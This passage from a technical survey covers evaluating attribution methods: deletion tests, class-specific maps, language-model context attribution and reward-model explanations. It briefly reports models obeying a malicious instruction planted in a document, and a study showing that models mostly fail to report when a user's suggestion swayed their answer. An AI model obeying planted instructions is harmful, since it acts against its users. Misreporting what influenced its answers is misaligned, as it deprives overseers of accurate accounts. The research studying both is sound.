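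Elisha and colleagues propose deletion tests for such questions. To compare two classes, they record the gap between the two probabilities as they delete the highlighted pixels. This gap can change even when the margin between the logits does not. Removing the fur shrinks the gap between the dog and wolf probabilities from 0.46 to 0.42, although the margin stays at 1, because some probability moves from both classes to "cat".

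Recording only whether the predicted class changes can also conflict with a map of one class. Wang and Wang (2022), in *A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics*, give an example with a linear model, two features and three classes:

| Contribution to the logit | Class A | Class B | Class C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature 1 | 2 | 2.45 | 2.24 |
| Feature 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 3 | 2.45 | 2.24 |

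Feature 1 contributes most to the winning class, A, but deleting it still leaves A ahead by 1 to 0, while deleting feature 2 changes the prediction to B. Wang and Wang conclude that deletion tests should record the class score and not accuracy. This is right for a map of class A's logit. For someone who wants to know what would have changed the prediction, accuracy is the better score and a map of A's logit is the wrong explanation. However, accuracy discards the size of each change. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) notes this limitation for answer-flip rates in text.

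### Maps that belong to no class

Some attribution methods don't take a class as input, and others take one but hardly use it. *Understanding Individual Decisions of CNNs via Contrastive Backpropagation* (2018) applied layer-wise relevance propagation to a photograph of a zebra and an elephant. The maps for "zebra" and "elephant" were nearly the same, and each showed both animals. A version of the method that contrasted each class with the others separated the two animals. *CASE* (2025) checks for this problem without deletion by measuring how many top-rated pixels the maps for a model's two most likely classes have in common.

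Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026), in *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, compared class-specific and class-agnostic maps on breast MRI scans. They used 1,022 scans from the public ODELIA challenge, each showing a single breast and labelled "no lesion", "benign" or "malignant". They split the scans by patient, with 792 for training, 114 for validation and 116 for testing. In their classifier, a vision transformer processes each three-dimensional scan as a sequence of slices, and a second transformer combines the results into a prediction. It classified 57% of the test scans correctly.

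They tested seven methods:

- Last-layer attention and attention rollout use only the model's attention weights, so their maps are the same for every class. Rollout combines the weights from all layers.
- Grad-SAM, gradient attention rollout and GMAR also use the gradient of a chosen class, which makes them class-specific.
- Grad-CAM and HiResCAM combine a class's gradients with the network's internal activations. Grad-CAM averages the gradients first, while HiResCAM multiplies them with the activations point by point.

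Poolpol and colleagues removed patches in steps of 5% in four ways: replacing them with black, with white, or with the lowest intensity in the scan, or blocking the model's attention to them. The black and white values were far outside the range of intensities in the test scans. The table gives the deletion areas for the class-specific methods, averaged over the three classes, and lower areas are better.

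| Method | Black | Lowest intensity | White | Attention blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random ordering | 0.355 | 0.476 | 0.409 | 0.512 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.347 | 0.323 | 0.332 | 0.336 |
| Gradient attention rollout | 0.346 | 0.327 | 0.342 | 0.336 |
| Grad-SAM | 0.352 | 0.377 | 0.373 | 0.412 |
| GMAR | 0.355 | 0.376 | 0.369 | 0.412 |
| HiResCAM | 0.358 | 0.388 | 0.383 | 0.417 |

With black patches, no method differed from random ordering by more than 0.01, probably because a few black patches were enough to push the model towards one fixed output. The three class probabilities add up to 1, so a model that ignored the scan would score 0.333 when averaged over the classes, and all the black-patch results are close to that. Blocking attention separated the methods much better, and Poolpol and colleagues used it for the rest of the study.

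They conclude that the ranking of methods depends strongly on the replacement rule, but their figures support a weaker claim. Grad-CAM and gradient attention rollout were the best two methods under all four rules and never more than 0.01 apart, so the rule mostly changed how far they were ahead of the other methods. Grad-CAM also clearly beat random ordering with white patches, so not every extreme fill hid the differences.

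To compare these methods with the two that ignore the class, Poolpol and colleagues averaged each method's maps over the three classes. The next table shows the results with attention blocked. (GMAR's deletion area is 0.445 here and 0.412 above because the paper gives both figures for the same test.)

| Method | Deletion, class-specific | Deletion, averaged | Insertion, class-specific | Insertion, averaged |
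|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.336 | 0.475 | 0.637 | 0.528 |
| Gradient attention rollout | 0.336 | 0.409 | 0.621 | 0.537 |
| HiResCAM | 0.417 | 0.421 | 0.583 | 0.568 |
| Grad-SAM | 0.412 | 0.403 | 0.525 | 0.539 |
| GMAR | 0.445 | 0.444 | 0.531 | 0.531 |
| Last-layer attention | – | 0.407 | – | 0.562 |
| Attention rollout | – | 0.413 | – | 0.565 |
| Random ordering | 0.512 | 0.512 | 0.505 | 0.505 |

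Averaging moved Grad-CAM from the best deletion result to the worst apart from random ordering, and its confidence interval then overlapped with random ordering's. Poolpol and colleagues infer that class-specific methods owe part of their advantage to having information about the class, rather than to tracing the model's reasoning better. The results for Grad-CAM and gradient attention rollout fit this inference, but the other three methods hardly changed. The averaged maps also used the absolute values of gradients, whereas the originals discarded negative contributions, so averaging may not explain the whole difference.

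Whether Grad-CAM's advantage is unfair depends on the question being asked. If a doctor asks why the model called a scan malignant, a good map should use information about that class, and a method that can't should score lower. If a researcher wants to know which regions influence the model's output in general, a test that records one class's probability is the wrong test for both kinds of map.

### Starting confidence

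A deletion area also depends on the starting score. Suppose the score for one pedestrian falls from 0.8 to 0.4 to 0 as a tester removes the top-rated regions, while the score for another falls from 0.4 to 0.2 to 0. Both scores fall by the same proportion at each step, but the areas are 0.4 and 0.2. The second attribution looks twice as good only because the model gave the second pedestrian a lower starting score.

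Florez-Zela (2026), in *Confidence-Controlled XAI Auditing for Pedestrian Detection under Domain Shift*, measured this effect with YOLOv8s, a widely used object detector, on 300 pedestrians from each of two sets of driving videos, PIE and JAAD. The model score was the detector's confidence multiplied by how closely its box matched the original box. The attributions came from D-RISE, a version of RISE for object detectors, and the test blacked out pixels in a crop around each pedestrian.

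When Florez-Zela divided the pedestrians into thirds by the detector's confidence, the average area rose from 0.083 in the lowest third to 0.200 in the highest on PIE, and from 0.039 to 0.161 on JAAD. The area correlated strongly with the score before any deletion, at 0.70 on PIE and 0.82 on JAAD, so the rise doesn't necessarily mean that the detector's most confident detections had the least faithful explanations. The correlation wasn't peculiar to D-RISE, since it was similar, at 0.74 overall, for EigenCAM, a class-agnostic method.

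Dividing each curve by its starting score would fix the two-pedestrian example, but the result becomes unstable when the starting score is close to zero. Florez-Zela instead compared pedestrians from the two datasets whose starting scores fell in the same range:

| Starting score | PIE area minus JAAD area | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.2 | 0.005 | −0.004 to 0.015 |
| 0.2 to 0.4 | 0.034 | 0.013 to 0.055 |
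| 0.4 to 0.6 | 0.043 | 0.023 to 0.063 |
| 0.6 to 0.8 | 0.048 | 0.030 to 0.066 |
| 0.8 to 1 | 0.011 | −0.013 to 0.034 |

In the three middle ranges, the areas were still clearly higher on PIE, so starting confidence does not account for the whole difference between the datasets. The explanations may have been worse on PIE, or the detector may have had more redundant evidence for the pedestrians there, which would give even a perfect ranking a larger area. Comparing each area with that of a random ordering for the same pedestrian would help separate these possibilities, but the study did not do this. Florez-Zela also mentions occlusion, lighting and the size of the pedestrian as possible causes.

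### When a replacement value favours one class

Matching the starting score doesn't help if the replacement value itself looks like evidence for a class. Suppose a classifier labels a time series "pulse" if it contains a spike and "no pulse" if it is flat. Replacing the spike with zeros makes the "pulse" score fall sharply, so a good attribution for that class can pass a deletion test. But replacing points in a flat series with zeros only makes it flatter, so the "no pulse" score never falls and every attribution for that class fails.

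In *Class-Dependent Perturbation Effects in Evaluating Time Series Attributions*, Baer, Grau and colleagues (2025) found this kind of imbalance in real data. They tested five attribution methods on four datasets with ResNet and InceptionTime neural networks. Their *degradation score* is the symmetric relevance gain (lowest-first area minus highest-first area) over the first half of the points, so higher is better.

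On FordB, a dataset with two classes, InceptionTime's predictions for class 0 barely changed under any of the replacement rules, while those for class 1 often changed a lot. With random noise as the replacement, occlusion scored 0.18 on average, with about 0.34 for class 1 and 0.03 for class 0. The average therefore depends on how common each class is. The same attributions would average 0.31 if nine in ten series belonged to class 1, and 0.06 if nine in ten belonged to class 0.

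Baer and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty for the difference between classes:

adjusted score = mean score − ½ × |score for class 1 − score for class 0|

With two equally common classes, the adjusted score is the lower of the two class scores. Baer and colleagues used it to compare constant replacement values from −2 to 2. For occlusion on FordB with InceptionTime, 0.5 worked best, but the adjusted score was only 0.04. At −1 it was −0.08, meaning that for one of the classes, removing the lowest-rated points did more damage than removing the highest-rated ones. The best value differed for other datasets and networks. Baer and colleagues recommend reporting results for each class and using several replacement values that push the model towards different classes.

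A low score for one class could also mean that its attributions really are worse. Baer, Grau and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Why Do Class-Dependent Evaluation Effects Occur with Time Series Feature Attributions?*, using artificial series with a known pattern at a random position. In four of the eight datasets the pattern was twice as strong in class 1 as in class 0, and in the other four it was twice as long. The attributions located the pattern better for class 1 in seven of the eight datasets, but the degradation score was better for class 0 in six.

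The results for individual networks suggest why. The table shows results for integrated gradients on one dataset, where the pattern is a rising line that is steeper in class 1. The test replaced points with zero. A location score of 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

| Network | Location score, class 0 | Location score, class 1 | Degradation score, class 0 | Degradation score, class 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
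| ResNet | 0.07 | 0.28 | 0.45 | 0.05 |
| InceptionTime | 0.45 | 0.59 | −0.01 | 0.72 |

Both networks' attributions located the line better in class 1, but the deletion test strongly favoured class 0 for ResNet and class 1 for InceptionTime. The data, attribution method and replacement value were the same, so the reversal probably comes from what each network predicts when given zeros. For ResNet, replacing points with zeros seems to leave class 1 predictions largely intact, so the low deletion score of 0.05 is weak evidence about the quality of the attributions for that class. The location score is also an imperfect standard, because a network may need only part of the line to recognise the class.

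## Deletion and insertion in language models

A language model reads text as *tokens*, which are words or parts of words, and calculates a probability for every possible next token. It writes an answer by repeatedly choosing a token and adding it to the text. A tester can therefore record the probability of a single token or of a whole answer. The features can be tokens, whole passages, or properties of a text such as politeness.

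Deleting a token removes its information but also alters the rest of the input. Deleting "not" from "the film is not dull" leaves a fluent sentence with the opposite meaning, while deleting "film" leaves an ungrammatical one. Either deletion also moves every later token one position earlier, and models use position. Replacing the token with a placeholder keeps the positions but leaves a gap that ordinary text doesn't have.

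When the output is a whole answer, the usual score is the probability of the model's original wording. Suppose a prompt contains a visitor guide that lists a museum's opening time as "9 a.m." and a review that mentions the doors opening at nine, and the model answers "9 a.m." Without the guide, the model might answer "nine o'clock" instead. The probability of "9 a.m." could then fall from 0.9 to 0.1 even though the model would still give the right time, so the guide is necessary only for the answer's wording.

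### Fluent edits instead of gaps

Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh (2024), in *Counterfactuals As a Means for Evaluating Faithfulness of Attribution Methods*, replace deleted words with new ones. They check the attributions of a predictor, which labels a text, and use an editor to rewrite the text.

1. Train the editor on texts with 5% to 50% of the tokens masked. It sees the masked text and its label, and learns to restore the original.
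2. Rank the tokens by how much they favoured the predictor's chosen label over the runner-up.
3. Mask the top 10% of tokens and ask the editor to fill the gaps so that the text fits the runner-up label.
4. If the predictor's label doesn't change, mask another 10%, up to a limit of 50%.

The result is the average percentage masked, so lower is better. A text whose label never changes counts as 50%.

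The predictors were two versions of Gemma-2b, a small language model, one with extra training on each dataset and the other a general model that follows instructions. To check whether the edited texts were unfamiliar, Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh measured the probability each predictor assigned to 200 original sentences from film reviews. They counted an altered sentence as off-distribution if it was less probable than 99% of the originals. The table shows the results when a gradient method chose the tokens.

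| Replacement | Off-distribution, specially trained model | Off-distribution, general model |
|---|---|---|
| Editor 1 (Pythia-1.4B) | 1.1% | 1.4% |
| Editor 2 (Pythia-2.8B) | 0.4% | 2.6% |
| Editor 3 (GPT-J-6B) | 0.7% | 8.3% |
| Token erased | 0.3% | 19.9% |
| Attention to token blocked | 0.1% | 80.9% |
| Mask symbol | 0.0% | 94.8% |
| "Unknown word" symbol | 0.6% | 97.5% |

For the general model, the editors clearly produced more natural text. The low figures for the specially trained model are harder to interpret, because the check may not work on that model. A sentence full of mask symbols is not ordinary text, but Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh cite evidence that this kind of training makes models less sensitive to unusual wording.

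With the general model, the three editors also gave similar rankings of six attribution methods, whereas the other replacement rules gave rankings that agreed little. This is encouraging, but all three editors had the same training and instructions, so they could share a bias.

The differences between methods were modest. On film reviews, with the specially trained model and the first editor, a simple gradient method required masking 33.5% of the tokens, compared with 44.6% for random ordering. Integrated gradients required masking 45.7%, although Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh calculated them with only five steps along the path from the reference. On news articles, no method consistently beat random ordering for the general model.

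This test also checks a different claim from a deletion test, because the editor adds evidence for the other label. In "the acting is good", masking "is" lets the editor write "isn't", which reverses the label even though "is" was not evidence of a good review. The test is better suited to finding where a small edit would change the prediction than to finding the words that supported the original prediction. Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh add that the editor may exploit shortcuts in the predictor.

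### Keeping the same number of words

Some tests for text use attributions as probabilities. If a token's attribution is 0.8, the sufficiency version keeps the token 80% of the time and otherwise sets the numbers that represent it inside the model to zero. The comprehensiveness version instead removes the token 80% of the time. Both measure the change in the probabilities of all possible next tokens, not only the chosen one.

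These tests favour methods that give high attribution values to every word. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* shows this with film reviews and the open model Llama. Random attributions kept 80 words on average, while integrated gradients kept 18. The random attributions scored better on sufficiency (0.132 against 0.089) only because the model saw more of the review.

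The paper's remedy is to raise each method's attributions to a power α, chosen so that every method keeps the same expected share π of the m tokens:

(1/m) × Σᵢ sᵢ^α = π

Here sᵢ is the attribution of token i. For example, if two tokens have attributions of 0.9 and 0.3, the test keeps 60% of them on average, while attributions of 0.5 and 0.4 keep 45%. Squaring the first pair gives 0.81 and 0.09, which also keeps 45%. The paper repeats the comparison for 19 values of π between 0.05 and 0.95 and takes the area under the resulting curve. The power preserves the order of the tokens but changes the gaps between their attributions, so the test does not check the original sizes of the attributions.

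With this correction, random attributions had the lowest average sufficiency on both Llama and Mistral, another open model. They still beat three of the eight attribution methods on comprehensiveness with one model and two with the other. The paper's own method, Grad-ELLM, had the best average comprehensiveness on both models. However, the number of layers Grad-ELLM uses was chosen for each dataset and model using these same scores, while most of its rivals ran with default settings.

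The paper also runs ordinary deletion and insertion tests, changing 5% of the tokens at a time. It records how often the answer has flipped rather than the answer's probability, so a higher deletion area is better. The paper describes flips as a more robust measure and notes that recording probabilities would favour *Value Zeroing*, a method that zeroes each token's representation and measures the effect. A test that zeroes tokens and records the change in probability would nearly repeat the calculation that produced the attribution. Counting flips makes the test less similar to that calculation, because a fall in probability from 0.55 to 0.45 flips the answer but a larger fall from 0.95 to 0.60 does not.

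The paper goes too far in calling Value Zeroing the theoretical upper bound when a test records probabilities. Measuring tokens one at a time identifies the best first deletion if the method and the test remove tokens in the same way. It doesn't guarantee the best order after that because Value Zeroing, like occlusion, gives no credit to a word whose evidence another word repeats. Even when the test recorded flips, Value Zeroing had the best average deletion result on Llama, 0.286 compared with 0.231 for random ordering. It took 45 seconds per review, compared with 0.3 seconds for Grad-ELLM.

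Deleting a token can also change which other tokens the model attends to. The paper therefore repeats its corrected tests with the attention weights fixed at their values for the original text. This version measures only the effect of the token's content. The ordinary version also includes the effect of the change in attention, which matters when the goal is to find out what would happen if the word were absent.

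### Tracing an answer to a passage

People often give a language model documents and ask it to answer from them. *ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) looks for the sentences in those documents that caused the model to make a statement, which can differ from the sentences that support it. For example, if the model misreads a sentence and makes a false statement, the misread sentence caused the statement even if no sentence supports it.

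ContextCite finds these causes by repeated deletion:

1. Remove a random half of the sentences, on average, by cutting them from the text.
2. Record the probability of the original statement, converted to log odds.
3. Repeat this at least 32 times.
4. Fit a linear model that predicts the log odds from which sentences are present, and use its weights as attributions.

The fit pushes most weights to zero, because usually only a few sentences matter. In one example, 32 runs were enough for a document of 98 sentences.

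Cohen-Wang and colleagues evaluate the weights in two ways. The *top-k drop* removes the k highest-rated sentences and records the fall in the statement's log probability, as in the early part of a deletion curve. The *linear datamodeling score* removes random sets of sentences and measures how well the weights predict the order of the resulting probabilities. ContextCite matched or beat attention, gradients and other simple methods on both measures. When a model obeyed a malicious instruction planted in a document, ContextCite ranked that instruction first more than 95% of the time.

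The second evaluation closely matches how ContextCite works, since both use random removals and the same way of cutting text. A high score is good evidence that the weights predict the effect of cutting sentences, but weaker evidence that they predict the effect of removing sentences in other ways.

A linear fit can also hide how two sentences work together. Suppose the statement's score is either 0 or 1 and depends on two sentences. The table compares the effect of removing each sentence alone with the weights from a simplified version of ContextCite's fit, which leaves out the log odds and the penalty that shrinks weights towards zero.

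| Attribution (first sentence, second sentence) | Either sentence is enough | Both are necessary |
|---|---|---|
| Remove one sentence at a time | (0, 0) | (1, 1) |
| Linear fit to random removals | (0.5, 0.5) | (0.5, 0.5) |

Removing random sets of sentences shows that two redundant sentences matter, which removing one sentence at a time misses. But two sentences that the model must combine get the same weights, so a reader can't tell from the weights whether removing just one would change the answer.

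The position of a statement in the answer also matters. ContextCite leaves the earlier part of the answer in place when it scores a later statement. If the model has already written that the museum opens at 9 a.m., it can repeat the time later without the guide. The guide may then look unimportant for the later statement, although the model needed it for the first.

ContextCite needs dozens of extra runs for every answer. Its successor, AT2, learns to use attention to predict the effects of removals. A model has many *attention heads*, each with its own pattern of attention, and only some of them reveal which passages matter. Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025), in *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, learn one weight for each head from 2,000 examples with 32 removals each, or about 64,000 runs. A passage's attribution is then the weighted sum of the attention it receives. Computing the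 attributions for a new answer takes less than half as long as a single run of the model, and they are about as good as those from many removals. Averaging all the heads equally worked much worse on one of the models they tested.

AT2 learns from removals that block attention to randomly chosen tokens rather than deleting them, so the remaining tokens keep their positions. In Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh's test, blocking attention to scattered tokens made most texts out-of-distribution for the general model, so AT2 may be learning partly from how a model responds to unfamiliar input. Although AT2 trains only on single tokens, its attributions also worked well for whole sentences.

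AT2 can also attribute an answer to the intermediate reasoning that some models write before answering. Removing one sentence of this reasoning leaves the later sentences unchanged, although the model might not have written them without it. A low attribution therefore means only that the answer depends little on that sentence when the rest of the reasoning is kept.

### Adding and removing a property

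Some features of a text, such as its directness or length, don't correspond to particular tokens. *Reward models* score answers, and developers use the scores to train language models to write answers that people prefer. A developer may want to know whether a reward model gives higher scores to direct answers or just to long ones.

He, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *RewardExplainer*, train a language model to propose such explanations from two answers to the same question, one of which the reward model scored higher. A proposed property might be "directly answers the question before providing additional context". They then test each property in both directions:

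1. A second language model checks that the property is present in the higher-scored answer and missing or much weaker in the lower-scored one. It marks a few short phrases as evidence.
2. An editing model adds the property to the lower-scored answer, changing as little else as possible. The addition succeeds if the reward rises.
3. The editing model removes the property from the higher-scored answer. The removal succeeds if the reward falls.

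These are two of their examples, for the misleading questions "Why can cattle fly?" and "Why are waves always on land?":

| Property | Reward of the lower-scored answer, before and after adding | Reward of the higher-scored answer, before and after removing |
|---|---|---|
| Answers before giving context | 0.30 → 3.03 | 7.06 → 5.75 |
| Asks which type of wave the user means | −4.16 → −1.69 | 4.63 → 4.31 |

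Adding a property could raise the reward only because the editing model improves whatever it edits, for instance by tidying a clumsy sentence. Removing a property could lower the reward only because editing a good answer tends to damage it. Neither explanation alone accounts for a property that passes both tests, because rewards would rise after any edit under the first and fall under the second. Passing both tests also shows that the property affects the reward in two different answers, so the effect is less likely to depend on something peculiar to one of them.

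For one reward model, FsfairX, 65% of the explanations from the best version of RewardExplainer passed the addition test and 59% passed the removal test, but only 48% passed both. About a quarter of the explanations that passed the addition test therefore failed the removal test. Explanations from OpenAI's GPT-4o passed both tests 36% of the time. Part of RewardExplainer's lead comes from training that GPT-4o did not have, in which He and colleagues trained RewardExplainer to prefer explanations that passed both tests on other answers.

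A property can pass both tests and explain only part of the preference. In the cattle example, the original gap between the answers was 6.77 points. Adding the property closed 2.73 points of it and removing the property closed 1.31, so the same answer stayed ahead in both tests. Any change in the right direction counts as a pass, however small, so a property can also pass by luck.

He and colleagues also used their explanations to correct reward models. In cases where the reward model disagreed with people, they looked for properties that passed both tests, such as padding an answer with repetition. They added these properties to answers that people had rejected and trained the reward model to keep scoring those answers lower. On a benchmark of such weaknesses, FsfairX's accuracy rose from 70.2% to 77.8%, compared with 74.8% after training on the same amount of ordinary data. This is some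 independent evidence that the properties had influenced the model.

### When a rewrite changes something else

The main threat to these tests is that the edit changes more than the property being tested. In the cattle example, the lower-scored response contradicted itself about whether cattle can fly. Adding "No—cattle cannot fly" put an answer first but also made the response clearer. In the wave example, the new question replaced an irrelevant one about waves on the moon. This may be why the addition raised the reward by 2.47, while the removal, which only deleted the closing offer to be more precise, lowered it by 0.31.

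Testing both deletion and insertion doesn't solve this problem if adding or removing the property also causes the unwanted change. Suppose a reward model gives longer answers higher rewards, whatever they contain. Adding examples makes an answer longer and raises the reward, and removing them makes it shorter and lowers the reward. "Gives examples" passes both tests even though the reward model responds only to length.

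He and colleagues try to keep the edits small by giving the editing model the marked phrases. On 50 pairs of answers, they compared these edits with direct requests to add or remove the property. An AI judge rated from 1 to 10 how well each edit changed the property and preserved the rest. For removals, the average rose from 7.97 with direct requests to 9.32 with the marked phrases, but for additions it rose only from 9.38 to 9.60. The judge was the same model that wrote the edits, though a second judge also preferred the edits made with the marked phrases. Untargeted random edits scored far lower. It would also be useful to know how often random edits of the same size pass both reward tests, since that rate would be a baseline, like random ordering in a deletion test.

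*RATE* (2024) uses a second rewrite as the control. Suppose a property adds 1 point to an answer's score, and the editing model's polished style adds 0.5 to anything it rewrites. An answer with the property scores 5. Rewriting it without the property gives 5 − 1 + 0.5 = 4.5, so the property seems to add only 0.5. If the editing model then puts the property back, the new version scores 5.5. Comparing the two rewrites gives the correct value of 1, because both have the polished style.

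In *RATE*'s experiments, single and double rewrites gave significantly different estimates of how much properties such as complexity and helpfulness affected the reward, so the side effects of rewriting are large enough to change the estimates. The double rewrite may not remove all of them, because it cancels only the side effects that the two rewrites have in common. It wouldn't help with the examples that also add length.

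### What a model says it used

A tester can avoid rewriting if the feature is a separate piece of the prompt. Zhou, Sang and colleagues (2026), in *Did the Model Use That?*, add a suggestion, such as a user's guess at the answer, to a question. Removing the suggestion leaves an ordinary question. They then check whether the model correctly reports that the suggestion influenced its answer.

They generate four answers without the suggestion. The suggestion counts as *influential* if the model gives the suggested answer with the suggestion present, but at most once in the four answers without it. The suggestion counts as non-influential if the model gives the suggested answer at least three times without it, or doesn't give that answer even with the suggestion present. They leave out cases where exactly two of the four answers match the suggested one. A judge model compares the meaning of the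 answers, so a change of wording alone should not count as influence.

The model must end each answer with a line naming any information it relied on, or "none". Zhou and colleagues score these lines by *balanced accuracy*, the average of two rates: how often the model names an influential suggestion, and how often it omits a non-influential one. A model that always names the suggestion, or never does, scores 0.50.

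Eleven leading models scored between 0.50 and 0.66 in October 2026. Nine of them named an influential suggestion in at most 31% of cases. GPT-5 mini did so in 71% of cases, but also named 65% of the suggestions that made no difference.

Zhou and colleagues then trained smaller models on the models' own answers, replacing only the last line of each answer with one that matched the measured influence. They call this method CREDIT. The table shows the results for Qwen3-8B, a small open model.

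| Training | Balanced accuracy | Influential suggestions not named | Non-influential suggestions named |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.49 | 100% | 1% |
| None, but with instructions explaining the removal test | 0.51 | 96% | 3% |
| Acknowledge influence in the reasoning only | 0.50 | 100% | 0% |
| CREDIT with shuffled labels | 0.50 | 78% | 22% |
| CREDIT | 0.86 | 14% | 14% |

The shuffled labels are an important control because they taught the model the same format without showing it when a suggestion had mattered. Its accuracy stayed at chance. When trained to acknowledge influence in its reasoning, the model did so with a balanced accuracy of 0.74, but it did not repeat the acknowledgment in its final answer.

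A model could still score well by naming every suggestion that matches its answer. Zhou and colleagues therefore also measured accuracy separately on answers that agreed with the suggestion, where this strategy scores 0.50. CREDIT raised Qwen3-8B's accuracy on these answers from 0.49 to 0.77. The improvement transferred to some kinds of information not included in training, but hardly at all to notes in the system prompt, the developer's instructions that precede a conversation.

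The labels were fairly reliable. In a simulation that redrew the four answers, 97% to 98% of the labels stayed the same. When people reviewed 100 of the trained model's errors, they questioned eight labels. In one case, the judge had treated "rain" and "raindrops" as different answers, so the wording problem was not fully solved.

A model could accurately report whether a suggestion influenced its answer without observing its own reasoning, because models are more likely to follow suggestions on harder questions. Among answers that adopted the suggestion, a separate classifier that saw only the question and the suggested answer ranked a case where the suggestion had influenced the model above one where it hadn't 78% of the time. Adding the model's own report raised this to 87%, so the report contained some further information.

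The labels also measure whether the model needed the information, and a model can use information it doesn't need. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that a suggestion can reinforce an answer without changing it. The problem is worse when two sources agree. If a user and a search result suggest the same wrong answer, removing either one alone may not change the model's answer, and the test then labels both as non-influential. A model that reported "none" would be marked correct, even if it would have given the right answer with both removed. In Zhou and colleagues' prompts with several sources, the sources always disagreed, so the results don't show how models report on sources that agree.

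## Spurious features, recourse and loan denials

People often use an attribution to decide what to change or check. A developer who sees a high rating for a watermark on an X-ray may suspect that the model relies on a *spurious feature*, one it should ignore. A rejected loan applicant may look for *recourse*, a change that would improve the decision. Both want to know what the model would do if one feature changed and the others stayed the same.

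Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) prove in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that two of the most popular attribution methods, integrated gradients and the marginal version of SHAP, can be no better than guessing at such questions.

### The impossibility theorem

The proof relies on two properties that both methods have. An attribution method is *complete* if its attributions always add up to the model score minus the average score over the reference inputs:

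Σⱼ φⱼ = f(x) − E[f(X)]

Here X is a random reference input, or a fixed one if the method uses a single reference. A method is *linear* if, whenever the model is a sum of separate functions of single features, each feature gets the attribution that its own function would get alone. For such a model, the two properties together allow only one answer:

φⱼ = fⱼ(xⱼ) − E[fⱼ(Xⱼ)]

The attribution is the function's value at the actual input minus its average value over the references. The formula does not include the slope near the actual input.

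Suppose a lender's approval score includes a separate contribution from savings. The applicant has $10,000 in savings and the reference applicant has none. The table gives the contribution from savings in four possible models. The contribution changes linearly between the listed points.

| Model | $0 | $9,000 | $10,000 | $11,000 | Attribution | Effect of saving $1,000 more |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
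| A | 0 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 5 | Score rises |
| B | 0 | 6 | 5 | 4 | 5 | Score falls |
| C | 0 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | No change |
| D | 5 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 0 | Score rises |

An applicant who takes an attribution of 5 as advice to save more would benefit under model A, lose under model B and waste the effort under model C. Under model D, saving more would help even though the attribution is zero, so a zero attribution does not always mean that a feature has no effect. Bilodeau and colleagues mention a study of cancer trials that drew this inference from Shapley values close to zero, concluding that an eligibility criterion had no effect on the trial's survival result.

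The theorem generalises the example. Suppose a user sees only the attribution and has to decide whether the score rises or falls near the input. Let h(φ) be the probability that the user answers "falls". Then:

specificity = the lowest value of 1 − h(φ) among models whose score rises

sensitivity = the lowest value of h(φ) among models whose score falls

specificity + sensitivity ≤ 1

Guessing by coin flip already gives a sum of 1. The same limit applies to any other pair of behaviours, such as responding to a feature and ignoring it.

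The theorem needs two assumptions. First, some reference values must lie outside the range of changes the user is asking about. This is usually true when the reference is a black image or a typical training set. Second, the class of models must be rich enough to combine any behaviour inside that range with straight-line pieces outside it. Neural networks of reasonable size can do this.

Given these assumptions, Bilodeau and colleagues can fix a model's behaviour near the input and then adjust the model further away to give the attribution any value they like. Models A and B are an example. A user who answers "falls" 80% of the time on seeing a 5 is right about B 80% of the time but about A only 20% of the time.

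This is a worst-case result over all models in the class, so it does not show how often attributions mislead people about the models they train. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore also average over a simple family of models, f(x) = axⁿ − x, where the coefficient a is drawn from a standard normal distribution. They compare the sign of the attribution at x = 1 with the sign of the slope there. They find that the signs differ for between a quarter and a half of the models when the average of Xⁿ over the references is between 1/2 and 1.

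The proof also requires the reference values to average zero, but the statement omits this condition. With n = 2 and equally likely references of −0.8 and 0.8, the signs differ for 31% of models. If the only reference is 0.8, they differ for about 2%. A reference close to the input makes the attribution much more informative about small changes.

### Why a good deletion score does not help

Deleting the applicant's savings means replacing $10,000 with $0. In models A, B and C, this lowers the score by exactly 5, as the attribution predicts. The infidelity for that replacement is therefore zero, and no deletion test using the same reference could reveal an error in the attribution. But the applicant still can't learn from the attribution whether another $1,000 would help.

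The deletion test works as intended, because it checks a claim about losing all the savings. Infidelity, computed with changes of $1,000, would give the attribution a poor score on model B.

### Experiments on trained networks

Bilodeau and colleagues tested whether the problem appears in practice. They trained ten networks on each of eight datasets. Five were tables, including credit approvals and chess outcomes, and three were sets of small images. For each network, they took 20 test examples, moved one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range in either direction, and recorded the output at 20 points.

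For recourse, the correct answer depended on whether raising the feature gave a higher average output than lowering it. For spurious features, it depended on whether moving the feature made the output vary more than in 80% of comparison cases. The resulting curves plot correct detections against false alarms at 40 thresholds.

SHAP and integrated gradients did little better than random guessing in almost every experiment. On the tabular data, plain gradients, LIME and SmoothGrad (which averages gradients over noisy copies of the input) sometimes did much better. These three methods use only the model's behavior near the input. On the images, every method was close to random guessing.

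The recourse results are weaker evidence than they seem, because Bilodeau and colleagues took a high attribution as a sign that raising the feature would raise the output. That inference fails even for a linear model, where a feature with weight w, value x and reference value r has attribution w(x − r). If w = 2, x = 1 and r = 3, the attribution is −4, although raising the feature raises the output. Dividing the attribution by x − r would recover the weight.

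This could also explain why integrated gradients generally did better in Bilodeau and colleagues' experiments when the reference was each feature's minimum than when it was the average. No value lies below the minimum, so for a linear model the attribution then has the right sign. Bilodeau and colleagues chose their rule because published applications use attributions this way. Their experiments are good evidence against that practice, but are less informative about what a more careful user could learn from the same attributions.

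The image results have a different weakness. Each question concerned a single pixel, but the version of SHAP for images hid groups of pixels.

### What still works

The theorem doesn't apply if the user knows that the model is linear, because the attributions then reveal the weights. It also doesn't apply to plain gradients, which are not complete. For a small enough change, the gradient always gives the right answer. For the four savings models, the gradient is 1, −1, 0 and 1 per $1,000. It can fail for larger changes, as it did for the bicycle workshop.

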